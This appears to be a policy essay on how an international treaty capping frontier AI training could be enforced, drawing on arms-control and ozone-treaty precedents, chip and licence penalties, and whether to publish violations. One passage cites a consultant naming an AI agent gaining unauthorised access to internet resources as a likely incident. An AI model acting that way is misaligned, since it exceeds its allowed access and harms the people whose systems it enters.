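The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. Its parties adopted its full non-compliance procedure in 1992. A party can start a case against itself by explaining why its best efforts have fallen short. Another party can submit a concern, or the treaty's secretariat can act when it notices a problem in the parties' mandatory annual reports. The secretariat's role is valuable because governments dislike accusing each other. A party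 that receives a query normally has three months to reply.

The case then goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties from different regions, which looks for an "amicable solution". The party under examination can take part in the discussion, but not in drafting or adopting the recommendations. The final decision belongs to the annual meeting of all the parties, whose agreed list of measures has three levels:

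1. Assistance, such as help with collecting data, training, technology or money.
2. Cautions.
3. Suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, including those that concern trade and funding.

Only part of this procedure is confidential. The committee protects information it receives in confidence, but its reports are public, and the parties' decisions name the country concerned. The procedure is therefore stronger evidence for helping before punishing than for secrecy. Chayes and Chayes don't insist on secrecy either. They think argument between the parties, often with a wider public listening, is an important way to clarify rules.

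Russia's case was the procedure's first hard test. Developed countries had to stop producing CFCs, apart from a few exempt uses, by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours told the other parties that they could not meet the deadline. Russia meant this as a request for more time, but the committee treated it as a self-report and opened a case.

In December 1995 the parties kept the deadline. They recommended international assistance, asked Russia for better data and a detailed phase-out plan, and restricted its exports of the chemicals to other former Soviet states. The meeting adopted the decision despite Russia's objection to the trade restrictions. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, then provided money, and donor governments later helped pay to close the factories. Russia had to keep satisfying the committee while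 the assistance continued. Its timetable slipped, but CFC production ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

Russia did eventually comply, though it is hard to tell how much the help, the conditions attached to it and the limits on exports each contributed. CFCs were also an ordinary industrial product with known substitutes, so donors could buy out the factories for tens of millions of dollars. A government that believes a secret model will give it a decisive military advantage would presumably ask for more.

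### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started talks that might eventually become a forum of this kind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York in September 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) and a communication channel for incidents. The announcement does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

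Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that each should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

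Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster Voice of America that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

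All of this would be useful for accidents, but as a compliance forum the arrangement lacks almost everything the SALT commission had, including rules to comply with. It is meant to let each government warn the other about a dangerous event, whereas the commission let each side ask the other to explain its conduct. The White House doesn't seem to want it to grow much, either. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The talks are also part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a question about a data centre could easily become a bargaining chip in an argument over tariffs.

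The presidents did agree on one rule when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but its wording is uncertain. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then gave a different rule, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. If one government accused the other of a breach, they would first have to argue about what they had agreed.

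The two countries can do better than this. In the same week, their navies and air forces held a regular meeting on safety at sea in Shanghai and reviewed how each had carried out agreed rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An AI forum could copy that annual review once it had rules to review.

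It is unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November, but as of 5 December there was no sign of a public account of the meeting or an announcement that they had postponed it.

### Buying time

The main objection to private talks is that a violator can finish the violation while they continue. The silo question took about four years to settle in Geneva, even though no one was violating the treaty.

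AI makes delay riskier. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second at best and achieving 40% of that in practice, would do about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day and pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 in three days. It would reach 1.7 × 10^24 by the end of the draft's five-day clarification period, and about 3 × 10^25 by the end of Montreal's three months. Once training is finished, the state can copy the model and admit inspectors to a site cleared of evidence.

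Defenders of diplomacy can reply that this objection applies only to talks without a deadline. A treaty could allow ten days for private talks. Unless the complaining state said by then that it was satisfied, the secretariat would send the file to the compliance body without a vote. Without automatic referral, someone would have to announce that the talks had failed, and diplomats tend to put that off, especially when the same two governments are also negotiating about trade.

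Referral helps only if the compliance body can act, so the suspect must not have a veto there, and the body needs its own deadline. Even then, ten days would be too long for the cluster above. The treaty could require the suspect to switch off the disputed cluster during the talks, as Baker and colleagues suggest for extreme cases.

A short deadline is also hard on the states that the managerial school most wants to help. A small government may need a month to audit a company's logs. The treaty could grant the month on condition that the government lets inspectors in and keeps the chips switched off. These conditions would prevent a cheating government from using the month to keep running the chips, though an honest one would also lose some computing time.

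## The case for consequences fixed in the treaty

Chayes and Chayes take high compliance as a sign that most governments mean to keep their promises. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, think it mostly reflects which promises governments make. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She hears very few wrong notes at fifteen concerts and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play. Governments similarly tend to choose treaties they can comply with, since few would spend years negotiating one that they expected everyone to break. A low rate of violations under existing treaties is therefore weak evidence that a more demanding one would survive without penalties.

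### Shallow and deep treaties

Downs and colleagues, who belong to the enforcement school, measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many treaties that states comply with well are shallow. SALT II would have let the superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50–70%, and most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. The timing of those cuts weakens the protocol as evidence for helping violators before punishing them, although closing the factories was a deep commitment for Russia.

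In one model, two countries that both charge tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a while. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment that lasts two periods. Even a permanent return to the old tariffs can support a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper treaties need more punishment.

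As in the compliance condition, the penalty has to match the violator's gain. Deterrence doesn't depend on fairness or on how much the violation hurt everyone else.

Their best example is oil pollution from tankers. Between 1954 and 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged 3 to 30 times the limit. From 1978 a new agreement required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and let governments detain ships without the right certificate. A day in detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine, and nearly every owner installed the tanks. (The penalty can't take all the credit, because a missing tank is also much easier to spot than a discharge in mid-ocean.)

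Some arms control treaties are hard to reconcile with this view. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and START cut the superpowers' warheads by about 40%, though neither had provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. This reply is fairly convincing for START, which the two sides signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but less so for the INF Treaty of 1987.

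### How deep a limit on frontier AI would be

MIRI's cap would be a deep commitment from the first day, because companies would have to stop doing something they already do. A treaty that only required them to declare large runs would be much shallower. The commitment would also deepen over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites an estimate that the compute used for top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or a doubling about every five and a half months. Even at half that pace, after two years a cap equal to today's largest run would be about a quarter of the largest run companies would otherwise attempt.

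Onni Aarne and James Petrie model the temptation to cheat in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Two rival states have an agreement, and keeping it is worth 1 to each of them. If one defects, the other does too and they race. Winning the race is worth *W*, the chance that the race ends in catastrophe is *d*, and the first to defect wins with probability *q* if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. A state keeps the agreement if

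$$W(1-d)\,q < 1$$

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, which they consider reasonable, the agreement holds as long as *q* is below 0.74. If a government instead values winning at *W* = 2, the limit falls to 0.56.

The only punishment in this model is that the other side starts racing. Suppose *W* is 2 and *q* is 0.7. Defecting is then worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26, so to deter it, additional penalties would have to reduce that payoff by more than 0.26, or about a quarter of what the agreement is worth to the defector. They would also have to take effect before the race is over, since a state with a decisive lead could presumably ignore them. That is a good reason to agree on the penalties before anyone cheats.

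### Goldschmidt's proposals

Pierre Goldschmidt used to run the inspections department of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, proposed that the UN Security Council adopt a binding resolution in advance, naming no country, to settle what happens once the IAEA has found a state in non-compliance:

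1. At the IAEA's request, the Council orders the state to give inspectors wider access to people, places, information and documents. The agency reports within 60 days on whether the state is cooperating.
2. If it isn't, the Council orders it to suspend uranium enrichment and other sensitive work. The agency reports again within 60 days.
3. If the state still refuses, all other countries must suspend military cooperation with it.

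After that, the Council would follow its usual process to decide what to do. Goldschmidt chose the loss of military cooperation as the consequence because it would not hurt the population. The extra inspection rights would end once the agency concluded that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities and that its declarations were correct and complete.

Goldschmidt had Iran in mind. In November 2003, Iran had no working centrifuge plant at Natanz, its main enrichment site. The IAEA's board did not report Iran to the UN Security Council until February 2006, and the Council's first binding resolution came that December. By then Iran's programme was much further along. Goldschmidt thinks the board would probably have reported the case in 2003 under his rule, because Iran could not have used its cooperation as a bargaining chip, though this can't be tested.

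The same delay has since happened again. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not refer it to the Council until 9 September 2026 (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). An automatic rule would have removed those fifteen months, but not the years the board had already spent deliberating before it made the finding (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2026).

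Goldschmidt's later version of the plan, in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018), has a weaker highest step. If the state had not met the demands after 60 days, the Council would meet at once to adopt sanctions, but the plan does not set their level, and the permanent members would keep their vetoes. For a state that leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Goldschmidt suggests that each permanent member declare that it does not intend to cast the only veto against sanctions. Even then, Russia and China could block sanctions together.

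### Automatic or by vote

A treaty can require a vote to impose a penalty, impose it automatically, or impose it unless the parties vote it down. World trade law has moved from the first to the last. Under the old trade agreement, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and the members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization now adopts rulings and authorises retaliation unless every member objects, including the country that won. Downs and colleagues doubt that states would have agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers without this change. (Snapback, which restores suspended sanctions unless there is a decision to stop them, follows the same logic.)

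Someone still has to find that a violation took place. *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (Ford, 2009) points out that automatic penalties would move the real decision from the Security Council to the IAEA's board. Ford had attended board meetings on Iran for the US State Department and thought the board was already badly politicised. An earlier case supports his worry. In February 1993 the board criticised North Korea but deliberately avoided the word "non-compliance", because using it would have obliged the board to report the case to the Council. The board made that finding in April.

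An AI treaty could avoid some of this by attaching automatic consequences to events that need little interpretation, such as inspectors not being let into a building within 24 hours. Other questions require judgement, such as whether two training stages count as one run. For those, a penalty that applies unless the parties vote it down seems better, and the suspected party should not have a vote.

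Some data on automatic triggers exists, but it concerns inspections rather than penalties. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. One of its six variables is whether inspections happen automatically or the inspected state can delay or reject them. START I scored highest, at 58.69. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory, scored 36.47, partly because of its automatic triggers, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. These scores are evidence that states have sometimes accepted inspections they could not easily refuse, but not that automatic triggers improve compliance. The score measures what a treaty provides for, so an automatic trigger raises it whether or not states comply.

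Three of the four highest-scoring treaties are between Washington and Moscow, and Wan and colleagues find that agreements with many parties have weaker verification, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. An AI treaty might therefore get automatic inspections more easily if it started with the United States and China.

### How large, and for how long

If the treaty lists its penalties, a government can work out what would happen if it cheated, and its trading partners have less room to avoid imposing those penalties. But a government may also decide that a violation is worth the listed penalty. A council with discretion can respond to the details of the case, but it can also decide to do nothing. A sensible compromise would be a fixed minimum penalty that the council may increase but not waive.

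The minimum penalty should rise with the violator's gain. Suppose a state exceeds the cap by 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors catch about half of such overruns. To deter the next overrun, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain, so the treaty could deduct more than 4 × 10^23 FLOP from the state's later training runs. A careless company could tolerate that deduction, and the penalty would grow automatically for a large secret run. It would still be too small if computing now were worth much more than computing later, as it would be in a race.

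Penalties also need a rule for ending them. Goldschmidt's proposal ties the end to a finding by the inspectors, which gives the penalised state a definite goal. A promise to end penalties is harder to keep when they depend on national law. The AI Overwatch Act, a US bill, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules and could make restrictions on chip sales to China harder to loosen, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If the bill passed, a president who promised to restore China's chip supply once it complied might be unable to do so.

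### More inspections

Extra inspections are the mildest penalty and among the fastest, since the treaty's agency can send a team within days if the host lets it in. Goldschmidt's list of wider access rights is easy to apply to AI. Inspectors would interview engineers, read chip purchase records and visit military sites under conditions that protect unrelated secrets.

Inspectors cannot inspect a building that nobody knows about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They add that the research organisation Epoch AI had located the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. The hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s that could exceed MIRI's cap in three days would be at the limit of what satellites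 can reliably detect.

### Chips and the machines that make them

The penalty people usually have in mind for violating an AI treaty is cutting off the supply of chips, because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, and three firms make most of the memory these chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea therefore hold most of the power to impose this penalty.

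Cutting off a violator's chip supply works slowly because the violator keeps the chips it already has. The notes to the draft treaty by If Anyone Builds It put the useful life of chips at a few years. If chips last four years and a state has bought them at a steady rate, it will still have three quarters of them a year after the cut-off. Withholding manufacturing equipment takes even longer to have an effect, although refusing to maintain machines already delivered would probably hurt sooner.

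A state with its own chip industry can eventually escape the penalty. China is trying to replicate every step of the supply chain, though the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes its progress as slow. The penalty would not work against the United States, because it controls much of the chain. It should work well against almost any other country if China and the United States both take part.

Washington has also already imposed much of this penalty on China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it could license for sale there. ASML still expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, but the Match Act would press allies to restrict that trade too. As of 4 December 2026, the leaders of Congress had agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence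 bill. If the restrictions are in place before a treaty exists, nobody can threaten China with them, but the United States could offer to lift them in return for compliance and reimpose them after a violation.

### Cloud and market access

Unlike a chip seller, a company that rents out chips can cut off a customer in an afternoon. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, The Standard reports, so cutting off access could penalise them even where chip sales have stopped. The US Commerce Department has new rules on remote access, and Nvidia supports a law that would give those rules explicit authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

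The penalty depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are and on the host countries taking part. It does not affect a state that trains on its own chips at home.

Governments can also stop buying from the violator. The MIRI team suggests import bans on AI services from countries that stay outside its agreement, and a treaty could apply the same ban to members that break it. Each importing government controls its own market, so a ban might take only weeks if the law already provides for it. It would hurt a company that sells AI services abroad but have little effect on a secret military project that sells nothing. Daley's proposed suspension of market access would have the same weakness unless it also covered other goods, in which case the violator's customers would bear some of the cost.

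### Licences that lapse

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed security system for AI chips. Each chip would have a separate processor, in a tamper-resistant case, that checks what the chip is doing and can enforce rules. One such rule would require the chip to have a current licence, cryptographically signed by a trusted authority. The authority would renew licences only for chips in good standing, and a chip without a valid licence would lock.

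This would solve what Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem. A state that says it has lost 2,000 chips can agree to have their licences cancelled, and it gives up nothing if the chips really are lost.

Whoever holds the signing keys controls the chips, and the effect of the penalty depends on whose signatures a chip needs to keep running. If the signature of any one major state is enough, a chip stops only when all of them refuse to sign. China could keep its own chips running by signing for them, so the penalty would work only against countries without keys. If the chips need signatures from both China and the United States, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign.

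The shorter the licence, the sooner the penalty takes effect. Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example for updates to a chip's rules, which would expire in a similar way. Three months is far too long for a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, whose licences would have to expire in less than three days to keep it under MIRI's cap. But with licences that short, a breakdown at the licensing office over a long weekend could halt legitimate work worldwide.

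Old chips without the mechanism would keep working, as would new ones from a country that makes its own and omits it. A capable government might also learn to tamper with the lock.

None of this exists at scale yet. The Chip Security Act, another of the three US bills, would make it possible to find diverted chips but not to disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Even the feasibility of tracking is disputed. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track chips, while the industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's tracking tool covers just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of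 the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to check for an operating licence. Because the licence would be American, foreign buyers might well prefer a slower chip that the US government cannot switch off.

### Would states still join?

Fixed penalties may keep states out of the treaty. Downs and colleagues accept that the choice may be between a strict treaty with few members and a lax one with many, and suggest starting with states that will rarely need to break the rules. For AI, a small group is useful only if it includes the United States and China. The MIRI team wants to reserve chips for members, which would strongly attract most countries but only weakly attract those two.

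Governments also like to keep the option of breaking the rules. Downs and colleagues argue that trade negotiators keep penalties low enough for leaders to do so when they face domestic political pressure. Unlike trade, a treaty against superintelligence may not survive an occasional violation. Still, a government that fears its rival will cheat has a reason to accept penalties on itself, because the same penalties protect it from the rival.

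Ford doubted that Russia and China would accept automatic punishment and thought that only modest steps, such as extra inspection rights, had a chance. The same seems true for AI. The two powers might agree to automatic inspections and to switching off a disputed cluster, and leave sanctions to a later decision. Either power seems unlikely to accept anything like Bennett Ramberg's nuclear plan, which Ford discusses and which would have gone from a formal demand in week 1 to military action in week 9.

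### Honest mistakes

A fixed penalty could also punish a state that miscounted. Goldschmidt would avoid this by penalising a refusal to cooperate rather than the violation itself. When Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme in 2003 and cooperated, the IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council imposed no sanctions in response.

Letting a state escape punishment by confessing when caught is fine for late paperwork but dangerous for secret training. Ford compares it to letting a burglar who gets caught simply pay for the stolen goods. The most the state can lose is the secret model, and it won't lose that if it has hidden a copy, so it still gains on average by cheating.

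The treaty should let states correct small errors without penalty, but penalise a concealed training run even after the state admits to it. A lower penalty for states that report themselves before anyone asks would still give them some reason to admit violations.

### Abuse of the off switch

Chip licences would give whoever signs them power over other people's computers. A government could refuse to renew a rival's licences during a trade dispute and claim to be enforcing the treaty. As safeguards, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting the mechanism only in specialised AI chips, never in phones or personal computers, and always letting small clusters run any workload. They also suggest that each side could build one of a pair of security processors, and every chip would lock if the two gave different results, so that neither side has to trust the other's design.

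If every state must sign updates to the rules, one state has another way to blackmail the others, because it can refuse to approve an update and wait for the old rules to expire. The treaty could let a majority extend the old rules, but with three signatories, two could still combine against the third.

They also worry that a state could secretly learn to bypass the lock. If China did, American chips would stay limited until American engineers found their own bypass, and China could build up a lead in the meantime. If the agreement relied on verification alone, the United States could respond as soon as it detected the violation. They therefore expect verification alone to be more stable, provided that detection is quick. Licences look safer for disabling missing or smuggled chips than for letting two rivals police each other.

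## The case for publishing verification results, and the case against

Most penalties in an AI treaty would need several governments to act together, but the treaty's agency can publish a finding alone and at very little cost. This practice, called naming and shaming, is meant to lead others to penalize the violator in some way. In the compliance condition, this penalty is *R*, the damage to the state's reputation, so the case for publishing depends on how large *R* can get and who imposes it.

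### What a reputation is worth

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues in *How International Law Works* (2008) that reputation makes states comply with international law. He had already set out the core of the argument in *Reputation and International Law* (2006), which is that other governments believe a state with a good record, so they give it more in return for its promises.

Suppose a state promises to close a data centre, and a rival values the closure at 100. If the rival thinks there is a 90% chance that the state will keep its promise, it will offer at most 90 in return. If a published violation lowers that estimate to 60%, the rival will offer at most 60. Each government lowers its offer out of self-interest, so nobody has to organise the punishment.

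In Guzman's model, other states expect a state with a good reputation to keep its word as long as the burden of complying is no greater than *X*. They expect a state with a bad reputation to do so only up to a smaller burden, *Y*. A state's reputation changes when it surprises them. Suppose *X* is 10, *Y* is 4, and the burden of complying with an AI treaty is 7. A state with a good reputation damages it by cheating, and a state with a bad reputation improves it by complying. If the burden is 2, everyone expects compliance, so complying doesn't improve a state's reputation, just as Iceland's reputation wouldn't improve if it kept a promise not to invade Lesotho. If the burden is 15, everyone expects cheating, so a violation doesn't damage a state's reputation.

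The compliance condition treats *R* as fixed, but in Guzman's model *R* falls to zero once the temptation is so large that nobody expects restraint. Publication would then deter violations when the temptation is moderate and do little to deter a government that expects a secret AI model to give it a lasting lead. Guzman's model assumes, however, that other states know what the violator stood to gain. In practice they would often be unsure, so they would learn something from a published violation.

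### Who would react

Other governments might see the violator as a threat, as well as discount its promises. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, argues that breaking a security commitment also signals a threatening lack of restraint. That seems right for a cap on training. If a state secretly built a prohibited model, its neighbours would probably worry more about what it wanted the model for than about whether it would keep its next treaty.

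Allies who favour sanctions need grounds for them. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), point out that when the United States released intelligence about a foreign nuclear weapons programme, it raised the possibility of sanctions under American laws of 1976 and 1978. A finding by an AI treaty's agency could also provide grounds for sanctions, particularly for countries with no intelligence of their own. A confidential finding might be enough for ministers, but legislatures and the companies that must obey an export ban will want public evidence.

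Domestic opponents can also use a finding against their government. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objects that Guzman treats the state as one long-lived person, when the decision whether to comply belongs to a government that may have two years left in office. Such a government has little reason to care about agreements its successors will fail to get, but a scandal at home would hurt it immediately. Because this pressure depends on elections and a free press, publication would probably hurt a government in Washington more than one in Beijing.

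Investors and customers don't have access to diplomatic channels, so publication is the only way to inform them. A company publicly identified as having carried out an illegal training run might lose loans, insurance or government contracts. But publication would also show customers that the company has a more powerful model than its competitors can legally build, which would appeal to some of them.

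### The World Internet Conference proposal

The World Internet Conference report of November 2025 recommends continuously assessing each country's participation in AI governance and its compliance, and "linking violations to international reputation". The aim is to increase the consequences of violations and discourage countries from withdrawing arbitrarily. The report also recommends regular public assessments of whether countries and international organisations keep their commitments, including promises of development aid. Its models are the World Trade Organization's reviews of members' trade policies and the IAEA's supervision of compliance.

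The trade reviews are an odd model for this, because WTO members agreed that the reviews should not be used to enforce specific obligations. The IAEA is a better model, but it has inspectors and a board that can find a state non-compliant. The proposal does not specify who would write the AI assessments or what evidence they would use.

Assessing participation and compliance together could also make the result harder to interpret. According to Brewster, Guzman separates a country's reputation for keeping legal commitments from its reputation as a good global citizen. A country that joins no AI agreements can't violate one, but it would score badly on participation. The World Internet Conference report itself notes that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. A country that signed every agreement and secretly broke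 one might still get a respectable average. It would be better to publish violations separately.

### How far the damage spreads

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that one violation damages all of a state's agreements. The United States was behind on its United Nations dues while it paid its NATO bills. Officials in each organisation based their plans on the American record with their own organisation and gave little weight to its record with the other.

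Downs and Jones think a violation gives other states reason to worry only about agreements that the violator values no more than the one it broke, and that are exposed to similar changes in how hard it is to comply. They expect reputation to work best in trade and security, where a recession or a military crisis can make many agreements harder to keep at once, and worst in environmental protection and human rights.

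An AI cap becomes harder to keep when a rival pulls ahead. The same pressure would strain other AI agreements and perhaps some arms control, but not a fishing treaty. By the second condition, if a government broke an AI treaty it valued highly, others would also doubt that it would keep any agreement under that pressure that it valued less. The damage would therefore be limited to those agreements, but they might still matter to the violator.

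Guzman accepts that states can have several reputations, but argues that each still gives them a reason to comply in its own area. In the 2008 book, quoted by Brewster, Guzman compares the reputational effects to ripples on a lake that weaken with distance. Brewster answers that a violation in one area may lead other states to expect better compliance in another. For example, if a newly elected Green party breaks a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, other states might reasonably trust that country more on environmental treaties.

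Brewster's other objection, which is more serious for AI, is that states hurt themselves by shunning a violator when everyone needs it to take part. Guzman expects reputation to help protect public goods, such as a stable climate, because many states can shun a violator without hurting themselves. But excluding a heavy polluter from the next climate treaty would be worse for the climate than the original violation. Excluding the United States or China from the next AI treaty would be similarly self-defeating.

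Powerful states also suffer less because their partners value them more, so Downs and Jones expect small and developing states to face larger reputational penalties for their violations. Downs and Jones also distinguish loss of reputation from retaliation by the injured state. If states comply mainly because they fear retaliation, informing a wider audience adds little, and the agency could tell the injured state in private.

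### When exposure encourages more cheating

Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken a treaty in two ways. Through what they call the pessimism mechanism, a state may learn that cheating is more common than it thought and conclude that its own violation would cause less outrage. Through the threat mechanism, a state may learn that an enemy has gained a dangerous advantage and break the rules to defend itself.

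In one model, an enforcer discovers that state A has cheated, but state B does not know. The enforcer can publish the evidence or hide it. If A would back down once exposed, the enforcer publishes, and B has no reason to copy A. If A would keep cheating anyway, publishing would give B proof that A is dangerous and that cheating works. The enforcer therefore hides the violation if A will not back down and B would cheat only if it knew. Otherwise it publishes, partly because someone may later expose a cover-up.

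They tested this on 13 cases of secret nuclear weapons programmes after 1967, counting Iraq twice, and relied heavily on declassified American documents. The United States hid what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In all five cases American officials thought the country would not give up its programme and that publicity might lead others to start their own. The United States disclosed its information in the other eight cases.

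By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought Washington could not make Israel give it up, and wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials feared that disclosure would lead Arab states to seek their own weapons or Soviet nuclear protection, and countries outside the region to refuse to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapon secret.

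The United States expected pressure to work on South Korea. From 1975 it quietly talked to countries that might supply nuclear equipment, leaked information to newspapers and threatened to cut military aid. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976.

All 13 cases fit the theory, though Carnegie and Carson concede that the Pakistani case has other possible explanations. The documents are good evidence of what American officials feared, but they cannot establish what publicity would have caused. *The New York Times* reported in July 1970 that the United States assumed Israel had a bomb or its parts. No Arab state has acquired a bomb since, although Iraq and Libya tried. Carnegie and Carson also count private sharing with another government as publicity, so the South Korean case is partly evidence for disclosing findings privately to the right people.

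The threat mechanism is a weak argument for secrecy in a treaty between the United States and China, because the rival with most to fear from a violation is also the party most likely to have discovered it. Secrecy might still spare that rival's government public pressure to restart its own programme. Pessimism seems a bigger danger, because an AI treaty would be new, and Carnegie and Carson think norms may be most fragile when they are new.

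Hiding violations also makes the agency's silence less reassuring. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is cheating, and the agency detects 90% of violations. If the agency publishes every violation it detects, its silence should lower B's estimate to about 2%. If it publishes only half of them, its silence should lower the estimate only to about 12%. Carnegie and Carson suggest that this problem helps explain why states gave the IAEA more power after 1991, when they discovered how advanced Iraq's nuclear programme was. An international agency has less freedom than a single government to choose which violations to reveal, and a duty to publish would reduce that freedom further.

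### Defiance

Shaming can also make the violator more stubborn. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the effect of shaming depends on who does it. A government may listen to an ally whose friendship it values. Rivals are often the most eager to criticize, but the same criticism from them looks like an attack, and leaders can win support at home by defying it.

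An accusation from a neutral agency would probably provoke less defiance than an American accusation against China, or the reverse, unless the accused government persuades its citizens that the agency works for the other side.

In one of the cases in Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, the United States publicised Brazil's nuclear programme without expecting Brazil to give in. In 1976 a Brazilian embassy representative said the programme would continue "against all internal and external pressures". According to the paper, American pressure angered Brazil and Argentina so much that they overcame their differences and cooperated on nuclear technology. Brazil dismantled its secret programme in 1990 and later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but publicity can hardly have done much to bring that about.

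Publicity has also caused a settlement to collapse. In 1975 Brazil secretly agreed to cancel an order for German reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used nuclear fuel, in return for American arms and security guarantees. Brazil backed out of the agreement after the American press found out about it. A government willing to close an illegal data centre quietly might similarly refuse if its citizens knew, so a negotiated remedy should probably stay confidential until the violator has carried it out.

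### Intelligence sources

Publishing evidence of a violation can reveal how a state obtained it. A satellite image of a hidden data centre shows how much detail the satellite can capture, and a leaked email may identify the person who leaked it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to expose violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. An international agency can help if it can use intelligence without revealing it.

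Carnegie and Carson's evidence comes from new data on intelligence disclosures and from all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that as the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained other powers in the 1990s, so better protection may not fully explain these changes. One drawback is that states that supply intelligence gain some influence over the agency. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, likewise considers sharing intelligence risky for both intelligence services and international inspectors, but critical to effective verification.

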